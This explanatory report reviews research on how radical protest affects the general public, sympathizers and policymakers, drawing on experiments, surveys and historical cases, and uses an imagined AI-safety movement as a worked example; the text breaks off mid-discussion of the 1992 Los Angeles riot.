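# How radical protest affects the general public, sympathizers and policymakers differently, and what that means for AI policy

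## What is a radical flank effect, and why does it depend on the audience?

A social movement usually consists of several groups that share a broad goal but disagree about how much to ask for and which tactics to use. The radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of the other groups. The moderate faction uses accepted tactics, such as lobbying or a march with a permit, and asks for less. A radical flank effect is a gain or loss for the moderates caused by the presence of the radicals. The effect is positive if the moderates gain and negative if they lose.

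The radical flank effect concerns only how radicals affect the moderates in their movement, so it is narrower than whether a protest backfired. Activists who block a road may become widely disliked but still help the movement's lobbyists, which is a positive effect. The effect is negative if the activists gain supporters but officials stop returning the moderates' calls.

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the phrase "radical flank" in a 1975 book about the women's liberation movement. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) summarizes her argument that lesbian and socialist feminists strengthened the bargaining position of reform organizations, such as the National Organization for Women, by pushing further than mainstream groups were willing to.

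The sociologist Herbert Haines coined "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of funding for American civil rights groups. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he argued that Black militants had on balance helped the civil rights movement, although many people believed they had set it back by provoking a backlash among whites. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) describes his evidence as mainly the outside income of civil rights organizations and, to a lesser extent, the civil rights laws of the 1960s. This evidence reflects the actions of donors and legislators, so a poll of white voters could have shown a backlash in the same years without contradicting him.

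### Tactics and demands

Chenoweth and Schock find three things in the literature that make a group radical: its methods, the amount of change it seeks, and its rhetoric and willingness to compromise. Methods and demands matter most here, and a group can be radical in one but moderate in the other. Professors who politely petition for a permanent worldwide ban on large AI models are using moderate tactics for a radical demand. Activists who chain themselves to a ministry's doors to get a public inquiry have a moderate demand, but their tactics are radical.

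This report divides radical tactics into disruptive and violent ones. Disruptive tactics, such as a sit-in or a road blockade, obstruct people or break minor laws without harming anyone. Violent tactics injure people, threaten them or destroy property. Not all researchers draw the line here, which makes their results harder to compare. Chenoweth and Schock define violence as physical harm to people or the threat of it, so broken windows alone would not qualify. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, use the single term "radical tactics" for a much wider range of behavior. In one of their experiments, an animal rights group's tactics ranged from blocking traffic to, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers, so it is unclear which part of the description caused participants' reactions.

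The same experiment separated the effects of a group's tactics from those of its agenda. Some participants read about a group with radical tactics and a moderate agenda, and others read about a group with moderate tactics and a radical agenda. Radical tactics changed how people saw a second, moderate group, while a radical agenda had much weaker effects.

Everyday labels often blur this distinction. Freeman (1975), writing about the women's movement, warned that the words "radical" and "reformist" were a poor guide to what a group wanted. Some "reformist" groups had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while the groups labeled "radical" mostly did educational work.

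Whether a group counts as radical also depends on who is judging it. Haines, in the encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, ties radicalism to the legitimacy that relevant outside audiences grant to a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics. Morgan notes that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a standard example of a moderate civil rights organization in the 1960s, had once counted as radical. Audiences can also disagree at the same time. The same sit-in may alarm a commuter, seem tame to a committed campaigner, and be a routine nuisance to an official who has dealt with protesters for twenty years.

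### The audiences of a protest

The idea that a protest has several audiences is older than the term "radical flank". In *Protest as a Political Resource* (1968), the political scientist Michael Lipsky drew on his studies of protest groups in several American cities and in Mississippi. He started from the problem that poor people without status or organization have nothing to bargain with when they want something from a city government. Fifteen of them sitting uninvited in the mayor's office cannot force the mayor to do anything, but they can reach other people whose opinion the mayor cares about.

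In Lipsky's account, protesters want something from a target but have nothing to offer in return, so they stage an unusual event. Newspapers and television carry the event and the demand to the target's "reference publics", the groups from which the target takes its cues. The target responds when those groups react, or when it expects them to. This can fail at any step. If editors ignore a sit-in, the reference publics don't hear the demand. If a mayor's reference publics side with the mayor, the protest shows how little support the protesters have.

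A protest leader therefore has to satisfy four constituencies: the group's own members, the press, third parties and the target. Lipsky's central claim was that they want incompatible things. Angry speeches can hold members together and win coverage, but they put off potential allies, and officials dislike negotiating with the people who make them. Lipsky noticed that several groups could ease this problem by dividing the public roles among themselves, so that each audience could listen to the speaker it preferred. Freeman (1978) later recommended a similar division of labor to feminists, with one group applying pressure, another conciliating, and neither answering for the other's actions. This approach uses the positive radical flank effect as a strategy, but both writers argued from cases they knew and could not say how often it works.

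Research on radical flanks needs to keep at least three audiences apart:

- The **general public** consists of people with no strong prior commitment to the movement. Researchers usually reach them through representative surveys.
- **Sympathizers** already share the movement's goal, whether or not they take part.
- **Policymaking elites** write or shape the rules. They include legislators, officials, regulators, company leaders and expert advisers.

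Company leaders belong in the last group because movements also pressure them directly. *The Targets of Social Movements*, which draws on 4,654 American protest events between 1968 and 1975, examines the argument that protesters also try to shape public opinion and pressure authorities outside the state. There is less evidence on companies. According to *The Radical Flank Revisited*, most of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from cases where activists tried to influence elected officials.

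These audiences overlap. A regulator is also a citizen, who may be stuck in traffic behind the blockade and may privately want what the protesters want. A footnote in *Protest as a Political Resource* describes city administrators who sympathized with a protest's goals but worried that its methods would reflect badly on their agencies. Freeman argued in 1978 that the confrontations of the civil rights and antiwar movements succeeded only when the protesters had supporters on the inside. If she was right, the difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic officials may sometimes matter more than the difference between officials and citizens.

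How closely elites watch the other two audiences depends on the issue. When few voters follow an issue, organized interests and experts have the most influence, a condition political scientists call quiet politics. The officials drafting a rule may then pay attention mainly to a trade association and a few advisers, and a shift in public opinion may make little difference to them.

### What researchers count as the effect

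Surveys and experiments mostly measure support, which can mean support for the radical group, for the moderate group, or for the policy both favor. These three don't necessarily rise or fall together. Simpson and colleagues, citing earlier studies, note that violence and property destruction typically lower support for the activists who use them and can also lower support for their agenda.

Radicals can help or hurt moderates, depending on how people connect the two groups. When people judge moderates against the radicals, the moderates look milder. This is called contrast, and it produces a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative when people extend their dislike of the radicals to the whole movement, which is called assimilation. Moderates can encourage contrast by publicly distancing themselves from the radicals, and the movement's opponents can encourage assimilation by insisting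 that the two groups are the same.

Donations and participation are a different kind of outcome, because they take time or money and come mostly from sympathizers. Researchers sometimes call them "public support" anyway. *The Radical Flank*, a pair of experiments on a British campaign over sustainable catering at a university and an American movement against fracking, used that phrase for people's intentions to participate and donate. In opinion polls, "public support" usually means only that people say they favor a cause, and many of them will never give it time or money.

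Then there are outcomes among policymakers, where the main distinction is between attention and concessions. Attention includes speeches, meetings, hearings and a place on the agenda. A concession is a change in a law, a rule, a budget or a company's practice. Lipsky separated symbolic rewards from material ones for much the same reason. He listed six ways in which officials could satisfy their reference publics without granting what protesters wanted:

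1. make statements and hold ceremonies;
2. fix a few well-publicized cases;
3. reorganize internally to deal with the worst complaints;
4. plead a lack of money or authority;
5. discredit the protest's leaders;
6. postpone the matter, often by ordering a study.

Housing agencies in New York City had senior staff ready to deal with any case that became a "crisis". This helped the tenants concerned, but without new money the agencies had to neglect routine services to do it. A researcher who counted official statements or emergency repairs would have judged the protests effective, even though the condition of housing across the city might not have changed.

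Lipsky's distinction concerns what officials give protesters, while approval and responsiveness describe how any audience reacts to them. Approval means liking the protesters or their action, and responsiveness means being willing to act on their demand. A minister may admire the courage of hunger strikers but do nothing for them, or detest a blockade but give in to it. Officials can respond without approving through either of two mechanisms. Under the threat mechanism, they concede because they expect refusal to bring more disruption. Under the signal mechanism, they respond because they learn from the protest what voters want and how strongly they want it.

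It also matters when researchers measure the effect. Chenoweth and Schock complain that the literature often conflates short-term gains, such as funding and attention, with a movement's long-term success. They studied 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede, and counted a campaign as successful only if it fully achieved its aim within a year of its peak, probably because of its own efforts. By that strict standard, armed groups fighting at the same time gave the nonviolent campaigns no overall advantage. Haines's finding about money is compatible with this result, because more funding falls far short of toppling a government, and militant civil rights groups are very different from armies.

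### One blockade, several verdicts

Suppose a movement wants limits on powerful AI systems. Its moderate group asks parliament for mandatory safety testing. Its radical group demands a complete halt to AI development and blocks the road to a data center for three hours. Nobody is hurt, but thousands of commuters are late for work. The results below are invented, but they could all happen at once.

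| Outcome | What a researcher might measure | Imagined result |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the radical group | Approval in a representative survey | Falls from 20% to 12% |
| Support for the moderate group | Approval in the same survey | Rises from 40% to 43% |
| Support for the policy | Share who want mandatory testing | Stays at 60% |
| Donations and participation | Gifts and sign-ups across the movement | Double for a month |
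| Officials' attention | Ministers' statements on AI safety | Rise from two a month to fifteen |
| Concessions | New laws or rules after one year | None |

We can easily construct a story that fits every row. In one version, most people resented the blockade and found the moderates reasonable by comparison, but the blockade gave them no new reason to change their minds about testing. Some sympathizers saw others take a risk and decided to give money or time. Ministers spoke because journalists kept asking, then ordered a review.

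A team that surveyed the public about the blockaders would report that the protest backfired, while a team with access to the movement's donation records would report that it worked. Both would be right, because two findings contradict each other only if they measure the same outcome in the same audience over the same period. The results in the table would also change if the story were slightly different. If the press had treated the two groups as one, assimilation might have hurt the moderates' reputation. If ministers had expected a blockade every week, they might have conceded something to people they disliked.

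The first row doesn't show how sympathizers differ from everyone else. Suppose sympathizers make up a tenth of the survey sample, and their approval of the radical group rises from 56% to 66% while approval among everyone else falls from 16% to 6%. Average approval is (0.1 × 56) + (0.9 × 16) = 20% before the blockade and (0.1 × 66) + (0.9 × 6) = 12% afterwards. The national poll would show a steep fall and a poll of the movement's own mailing list would show a rise, and both would be correct. Which figure matters more depends on who will decide the issue and whom they listen to. A referendum would depend mostly on the nine-tenths who aren't sympathizers, while a rule that a regulator drafts after consulting a dozen specialists might not depend on either group.

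## Does radical action turn the general public against a cause?

Hearing about a road blockade may turn people against the activists blocking the road, the moderate groups in the same movement, or the policy they all want. Researchers mostly agree that the more radical activists' tactics are, the less the public likes them. They agree much less about the effects on support for moderate groups and the policy, partly because these effects are small and partly because studies have compared radical protest with different things.

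### Support for the radicals

The best-known evidence comes from *The activist's dilemma* (2020), in which Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff describe six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they recruited hundreds of Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and measured their reactions to stories about protests. They called a protest "extreme" if people saw it as highly disruptive, harmful to others, or both. This definition covers disruptive tactics such as blocking a highway and violent ones such as vandalizing property, so the overall result doesn't separate their effects.

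In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme. The last three experiments tested why. Participants judged the extreme protests immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement. They then identified with it less, meaning roughly that they saw the activists less as people like themselves.

Feinberg and colleagues call this a dilemma because earlier research suggests that the same tactics raise awareness and pressure institutions. Some activists don't seem to see a dilemma. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that self-identified political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win popular support.

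A radical demand can reduce support for a group even more than radical tactics do. In the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, participants rated their support for an invented group on a seven-point scale. Average support was 3.94 when the group held marches and teach-ins, and 2.99 when it blocked traffic and doused meat trucks with blood. The group's demands made about twice as much difference. Average support was 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on factory farms and less meat-eating, and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop using animal products altogether.

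Europeans and Australians react to radical tactics in much the same way. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller et al., 2025) tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens reacted to four climate protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation, and damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions lowered support for the activists compared with a control condition, and more severe actions lowered it further.

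Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller experiments by Jarren Nylund and colleagues. One involved 178 psychology students in Australia, and the other involved 511 Britons chosen to reflect the country's range of political views. Participants thought worse of activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property than of activists who held placards at a peaceful rally. They disliked the blockade about equally whether it targeted a fossil fuel company's headquarters or ordinary shoppers, although the researchers had expected the target to matter.

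### Support for the moderates

Dislike of the radicals could help the moderates through contrast or hurt them through assimilation. To find out which is stronger, Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 Americans in total. Both followed the same steps:

1. Participants read about a first group. The researchers gave it radical or moderate tactics and, independently, a radical or moderate agenda, which made four versions.
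2. Participants rated this group.
3. They read about a second group, which was moderate. Everyone saw the same description.
4. They rated the second group.

The description of the second group never changed, so any systematic difference in that group's ratings had to come from what people had read about the first group.

In the climate experiment, which had 1,656 participants, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. It either held marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. These radical tactics were violent and much harsher than a sit-in or a roadblock. The second group, "Global Warming Warning", lobbied governments, educated the public and held peaceful demonstrations.

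Average support for Global Warming Warning was 73.15 out of 100 among people who had read about another group's radical tactics, and 69.31 among those who had read about moderate ones. Willingness to attend its events or sign its petitions was also higher, at 53.13 against 48.88. Contrast seems to be the reason, because people who had read about the group that threw stones rated Global Warming Warning's own tactics as less radical. The animal rights experiment gave a similar result. Support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group was radical, and 5.01 when it was not. Republicans, Democrats and independents all showed the effect.

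Both gains are small, at about one-seventh of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers are spread. If we picked one person at random from each condition, the one who had read about radical tactics would be the stronger supporter of the moderate group just over half the time.

The researchers warn that their design may favor contrast, because participants met the two groups within minutes of each other. Outside the experiment, someone might hear about a blockade in March and get a leaflet from a moderate group in May. By then they may have forgotten which group did what and remember climate activists only as a nuisance. Even the experiment showed a hint of assimilation. Once the researchers controlled for how popular participants thought Global Warming Warning was, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for it was negative.

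The experiments also had no condition in which people read about the moderate group alone. People in the "moderate tactics" condition read about two fairly similar groups in a row, and the second may have seemed redundant. The four-point gap could therefore mean that radicals help moderates, that a similar competitor hurts them, or both.

#### The M25 surveys

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest, ran a more natural test during a real campaign. It had learned in advance that the climate group Just Stop Oil would try to block the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people on November 4. Activists then climbed the gantries above the motorway over five days, and 1,415 of the same people answered a second survey between November 14 and 21. Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson and colleagues published the study in *Nature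 Sustainability* in 2024. The figures that follow come from Social Change Lab's own account.

The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental organization, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and support for its goals, measured by a separate question, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%. These rises alone are weak evidence that the blockades increased support, because the UN climate conference COP27, held from November 6 to 18, also put climate change in the news. Ideally, the study would have included a control group of people who followed COP27 but never heard about the blockades. Such people would have been hard to find, since 92% of respondents said after the campaign that they had heard of Just Stop Oil.

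The researchers instead looked at differences between respondents. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more between the surveys also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004). But awareness wasn't randomly assigned, so the blockades may not have caused these changes. COP27, for example, could have prompted some respondents to read more climate news, which could have both made them more aware of Just Stop Oil and improved their opinion of Friends of the Earth.

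Social Change Lab replies that if general interest in climate news were responsible, we might expect greater awareness of Just Stop Oil to go along with greater support for climate policies, and it did not. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since more news about a well-known charity could improve its image without changing anyone's mind about policy.

The measure of awareness also has a problem, because around 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of a made-up organization that the survey included as a check. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the effect of consistent exaggeration, but not the effect of the first survey, which may have made people notice the names. Both surveys also described the two groups side by side, so the worry about artificial contrast applies here too.

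Even if the link is causal, it explains only part of the rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each additional point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. This estimate is rough, and errors in measuring awareness could make Just Stop Oil's true share larger. The Climate Emergency Fund, which finances disruptive climate groups, presents the study in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* as showing 2.02 million additional supporters for Friends of the Earth, but that figure is the whole rise in support for the group's goals, including whatever COP27 contributed.

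#### Evidence against a gain

The French experiment found no sign that extreme tactics raised support for a more moderate climate group. If Fuller and colleagues divided their participants evenly, each of the five conditions had about 1,600 people, which is enough people that a gain as large as the one in the American experiments would very probably have shown up.

In Germany, whether radical climate protests turned people against the cause depended on which news readers were studied. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) examined coverage of two climate groups between 2018 and 2023. Fridays for Future mostly held authorized demonstrations, while Last Generation blocked roads and vandalized buildings and artworks. The researchers used a language model to classify attitudes in 2,376 news articles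 and 225,121 reader comments, then compared how attitudes toward Fridays for Future changed after heavy coverage of each group.

The odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 7% at a left-leaning newspaper and fell by 5% at a right-leaning one for every ten articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days. Readers of the left-leaning paper seem to have contrasted the two groups, while readers of the right-leaning paper seem to have lumped them together. Nearly all the comments came from two newspapers, *Die Zeit* and *Die Welt*, and people who write comments care more about politics than most. Still, the result suggests that an average effect near zero could come from two real effects in opposite directions.

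News articles showed a positive radical flank effect regardless of the newspaper's politics, but only because articles became less friendly to Fridays for Future after heavy coverage of that group, which Mayrhofer and colleagues interpret as fatigue. Articles did not become friendlier to it after heavy coverage of Last Generation. The American experiments also lacked a neutral baseline, so their results may include a similar decline.

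Over longer periods the advantage disappeared. At the left-leaning newspaper, the odds of a more favorable comment about Fridays for Future rose by 14% for every 100 articles about that group, but by only 7% for every 100 about Last Generation.

Chamberlain and Madsen (2025) systematically reviewed the research on flank effects. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, they found many cases in which radicals helped moderates, but thought a negative effect more likely when the radicals used violence. Experiments on violence have had mixed results. The moderates in the American climate experiment gained from a group that threw stones, and only one of the two experiments in *The Radical Flank* reported a gain for moderates from a violent flank. Social Change Lab suggests that radicals may help most in large movements, where the public can easily tell the factions apart.

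### Radical demands

In the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues, the first group's tactics affected how participants rated Global Warming Warning, but its agenda had no significant effect on any rating. This counts against the common political strategy of demanding something extreme to make a smaller demand look reasonable.

Research on policy proposals suggests the opposite. In six survey experiments, Americans judged mainstream policies either alone or alongside a more extreme alternative. Seeing a more extreme policy from the same side made respondents view the mainstream policy as more centrist and support it more.

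If the choice is between keeping the top rate of income tax at 37% and raising it to 45%, 45% is clearly the left-wing option. If someone adds a proposal for 90%, 45% becomes the middle option, and voters who like to think of themselves as moderate may find it more attractive. In these experiments, respondents placed the policies differently on the political spectrum, but their own views on the issues did not appear to change.

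Two features of the climate experiment help reconcile the two sets of results. First, Global Warming Warning had no target date for ending fossil fuels, so people who had read a demand to end them within one year had no other date to compare it with, whereas competing tax rates can be compared directly. Second, participants rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the moderate ones on a 100-point scale, but the radical agenda only 26 points more radical than the moderate one. The weaker contrast between agendas would be expected to have a weaker effect on the second group.

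There was even a slight agenda effect in the animal rights experiment, where people identified more with the moderate group if the other group had a radical agenda. So it seems too strong to say that only tactics matter. An extreme demand may well help a milder version of it, especially when voters see both at once. However, the proposals in the policy experiments weren't tied to any activists, and a real group that makes an extreme demand becomes less popular itself.

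### Support for the policy

A movement can survive the unpopularity of its radicals if people still want what it wants. The experiments disagree about whether they do.

Feinberg and colleagues found in five of their six experiments that people who reacted badly to extreme protests also supported the movement's central cause less, largely regardless of their ideology or previous views on the issue. The French participants became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

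Several other experiments found no such loss. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, radical tactics did not change participants' support for wider goals, such as eating less meat in the animal rights experiment and climate policies in the other. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, gave people different accounts of a mass obstruction by climate activists. People disliked the obstruction, but their support for the activists' goals did not change significantly. Adding vigilantes who intervened against the protesters made no difference to these reactions.

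Nylund and colleagues found that British participants were more concerned about climate change, and more inclined to act on it, after reading about a blockade than after reading about a peaceful rally. Nylund told Anthropocene that people may separate climate activists from climate action more easily than in other movements, or that support for climate action is now resilient because the problem is so widely recognized. This might explain why the result differs from those for animal rights or abortion, but not why it differs from the French result, which was also about climate change.

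Radical action may affect people's concern about an issue differently from their support for policies to address it. Someone can read about a blockade and become more worried about the climate but less willing to back a tax that the blockaders want. Researchers who ask only about concern will miss that drop in support.

People's politics and prior beliefs can also affect how they respond to protest. *The Cost of Climate Action* (2024) describes an experiment by Bugden (2020) that compared marches, peaceful civil disobedience and violent protest. Marches and, to a lesser extent, civil disobedience increased support among Democrats and among independents who believed that humans cause climate change. None of the three affected Republicans. Independents who did not believe in human-caused climate change reacted slightly against civil disobedience and violent protest.

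The M25 surveys showed a similar but weaker pattern. Support for climate policies rose between the two surveys, and Social Change Lab attributes most of the rise to COP27. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with slightly lower policy support, but the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The association tended to be negative among people with little sympathy for Friends of the Earth and positive among those with a lot. This difference was clear in people's overall levels of awareness and support, but not in how those levels changed between the surveys (p = 0.14). A clear difference in the changes would have been better evidence that the blockades caused it.

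Their earlier polling on Just Stop Oil's blockades of oil depots in April 2022 found no negative effect on policy support. The researchers speculate that the depot blockades did less harm because they involved more protesters and caused the general public less direct disruption. If so, the choice of target matters, contrary to what Nylund found, but the two campaigns differed in too many ways to tell.

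### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main comparisons. A dash means that there is no comparable result.

| Study | What radical protest was compared with | Support for moderates | Support for the policy or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Less extreme protest | – | Fell in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | A group with moderate tactics | Rose slightly | No change |
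| Fuller and colleagues | A control condition | No gain | Fell |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene | A peaceful rally | – | No fall, and concern rose |
| Social Change Lab | The same people before the campaign | Rose with awareness | No clear link with awareness |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | Coverage of the moderate group | Rose or fell, depending on the readers | – |

One popular explanation for the conflicting results is that laboratory experiments find backlash but studies of real protests don't. Mayrhofer and colleagues note that most findings of backlash come from experiments with fictional activist groups, which measure people's reactions to something they have just read about for the first time. Outside the laboratory, people see protests repeatedly, and their initial annoyance may wear off.

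The Climate Emergency Fund makes a stronger version of this argument and urges caution about experiments in general. It cites Brehm and Gruhl (2024), who found that Germans were 1.2% more likely to report concern about climate change in the two weeks after a climate protest, with no backlash in any part of the population. The fund has an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence is still worth considering. However, the study covers ordinary climate strikes as well as civil disobedience, so its average doesn't show the separate effect of disruptive protests. It also measures concern about climate change, the outcome on which Nylund's experiment found a positive effect too.

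The difference between laboratory and field studies can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments also disagree with each other. A meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) combined experiments in which people read news articles about protests. *Do protests work?*, a critical review of the literature, notes that reading about nonviolent protest made people more likely to express support for the cause, though what they say in a laboratory might not carry over to real life. The effect of reading about violent protest was close to zero and could have been slightly positive or slightly negative. Disruptive tactics fall between a march and a riot, and comparing violent with nonviolent protest doesn't show where between the two support begins to drop.

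Sample size probably explains more. If half of Nylund's 511 British participants read about each kind of protest, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. It would usually have missed a loss of support as small as the gain that moderates made in the American experiments. The climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues would probably have detected a loss of that size, but could easily have missed a somewhat smaller one. The French experiment had the best chance of detecting a small loss, and it did find a loss. These results would all be compatible if radical tactics reduced support for a policy by too little for most experiments to detect. That would not explain why concern rose among Nylund's participants.

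Whether moderates appear to gain from radicals probably depends mostly on the comparison used. The clearest gains appeared when people compared radicals directly with moderates, in quick succession or in the same survey. The French researchers used a control condition and found no gain. A movement that wants to know whether it would be better off without its radicals needs studies with a control condition. These are rarer, and a single preprint is weak evidence, so a small benefit to moderates in some settings remains plausible.

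Very few researchers have followed people long enough to see whether these effects last, and none of the studies above measured votes, as Omar Wasow did when he studied the Black protests of the 1960s. The best evidence on duration comes from an animal rights protest. In 2023 activists from Animal Rising ran onto the course at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, found that people who knew about the protest had more negative attitudes toward animals immediately afterwards. For instance, they were more likely to accept the use of animals for entertainment, according to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. Six months later the link had largely disappeared, according to surveys of 1,356 people.

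Attitudes toward animals in general improved over the same six months, in separate surveys of different people. Ostarek and colleagues suggest that the initial backlash might be a necessary setback for progress. The surveys can't show that it was necessary, since nobody knows how attitudes would have changed if the race had started on time. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* more cautiously concludes that disruptive protests for animals can damage public attitudes in the short term, that the damage may be temporary, and that there isn't enough evidence to say that protests reliably improve attitudes in the long term.

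## Does radical action mobilize people who already sympathize?

Defenders of radical action often accept that it puts most people off, but argue that it is still worthwhile because it rouses people who already agree. This could mean that sympathizers who hear about a blockade feel more strongly about the cause, intend to join a protest or give money, or actually do so, and each of these effects needs its own evidence.

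Sympathizers can also dislike what radicals do and still stay active in the movement. In interviews for *Legitimacy in the Repertoire of Contention*, Black Lives Matter activists worried that riots would damage the movement's image and reduce its support, but still thought riots were necessary. One activist, who regularly attended protests, would have preferred fewer riots because of the harm to people, homes and businesses.

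### Intentions to join and donate

The two experiments in *The Radical Flank* measured intentions. Each participant read one of three versions of a fake news article about a main protest group and a smaller one. Both groups were peaceful in the first version and violent in the second. In the third, only the smaller group was violent. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to support each group, for example by joining its protests or giving it money.

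As in the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, a group's description stayed the same while what appeared alongside it changed. The peaceful main group was identical in the first and third versions, and the violent smaller group was identical in the second and third.

The British experiment had 485 participants and concerned a university that was cutting back on sustainable catering. The violent group harassed people who ignored its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the moderates averaged 4.12 when they appeared beside this group and 3.36 beside a peaceful one. This gain of half a standard deviation is more than three times the gains that Simpson and colleagues found. But 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so the average response only rose from slightly unwilling to support the moderates to roughly undecided. Appearing beside moderates did not significantly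 reduce support for the violent group.

The researchers wanted to compare sympathizers with everyone else, but only 6.8% of the British participants scored at or below the midpoint on a measure of environmental concern, too few for the comparison. We could therefore read the whole experiment as a study of sympathizers, and it would then support the idea that radicals push them toward the moderates. However, the measure used broad statements, such as that over-consumption is a serious risk to humankind, and many people can agree with those without caring what a university serves at its events.

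The American experiment, with 455 participants, gave nearly the opposite result. It concerned a campaign against fracking in which the violent group rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed a company's property. Support for the moderates averaged 3.83 when the other group was violent and 3.56 when it was peaceful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average support for the violent group was lower when the other group was peaceful (1.91) than when it was also violent (2.70).

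*The Radical Flank* suggests that the results may differ because the American article described the two groups as former allies who had split over tactics. In an Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults, however, moderates gained from a radical flank when they distanced themselves from it but not when they endorsed it. This makes the explanation less convincing, because a public split over tactics should have helped the moderates.

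A simpler explanation is that the American experiment was too small. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, a plan to repeat the experiment, Kane (2025) calculates that a study would need 615 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one observed. The original had about 150, so it can't rule out a modest gain for the moderates.

### The direction of sympathizers' reactions

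The American sample varied enough in environmental concern for the researchers to compare more and less sympathetic people. They reported that sympathizers reacted more strongly to the groups' tactics. The table shows the average support their statistical model predicts for people one standard deviation above and below average environmental concern.

| Group being rated | Sympathizers | Less sympathetic people |
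|---|---|---|
| Smaller group, when peaceful | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Smaller group, when violent (beside a peaceful main group) | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Peaceful main group, beside a peaceful group | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Peaceful main group, beside a violent group | 5.2 | 2.6 |

Sympathizers reacted more strongly to violence, mostly with disapproval. It lowered their rating of the smaller group by about 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 points among less sympathetic people, a statistically clear difference (p = 0.001).

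Sympathizers' larger drop in support doesn't show that they judge violence more harshly, because they had more support to withdraw. The scale starts at 1, so people who gave a peaceful group 2.5 could lower their rating by at most 1.5 points. They lowered it by about three-quarters of that, while sympathizers withdrew a bit less than three-fifths of what they could. Sympathizers were still more willing than others to support the violent group.

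The last two rows are the best evidence for the claim. The moderates gained about half a point among sympathizers and nothing among less sympathetic people, as we would expect if a radical flank pushed sympathizers toward the moderates. But the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.107). Sympathizers also marked the violent group down further for appearing beside a peaceful one, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.150).

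The moderates' gain was also much smaller than the other group's loss. Among sympathizers, average support across the two groups was about 4.7 when both were peaceful and 3.9 when one was violent. This drop doesn't suggest that violence mobilizes sympathizers, but it doesn't prove that fewer would turn out either, since most people have time for only one group and might pick the moderates.

Fuller et al. and Anthropocene report opposite effects of radical protest on the general public's willingness to act on climate change. Both results are averages, so sympathizers could have reacted differently. Surveys around Just Stop Oil's M25 blockades found tentative signs of such a difference, but only in support for policies.

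### Voting after the Los Angeles riot

The most detailed evidence on what people did comes from Los Angeles. On April 29, 1992, a jury acquitted four white police officers in the beating of Rodney King, a Black man. In the riot that followed, 54 people died and more than 2,300 were injured. Californians voted in a primary about a month later, and political scientists used the results to measure the riot's effect on support for policies.

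The ballots in June 1990 and June 1992 each included one proposal to fund public schools and another to fund universities. The team treated school funding as a policy that would help the rioters' community, and used university funding to account for changes in how voters felt about education spending in general. For each voting precinct, they calculated:

effect of the riot = change in support for school funding − change in support for university funding

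For example, if support for school funding rose by three percentage points in a precinct and support for university funding fell by two, the estimated effect would be five points.

The average shift across 1,676 precincts in the Los Angeles basin was 4.9 points. The team estimated a shift of 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters, although they had to infer these figures from each precinct's results and racial makeup. The shift was larger closer to the intersection where the riot began. For Los Angeles County as a whole, the shift was only 0.3 points. If the team calculated it the same way, voters farther from the riot must have moved in the opposite direction.

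The team then looked for evidence of who was behind the shift. In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the basin registered to vote, compared with 5,579 the week before. Some of them would have registered anyway but were delayed by the riot, and officials extended the deadline by four days. But the last-minute rush was still larger than before a similar primary in 2004. The final five weekdays accounted for 45% of registrations in the final four weeks, compared with 31% in 2004.

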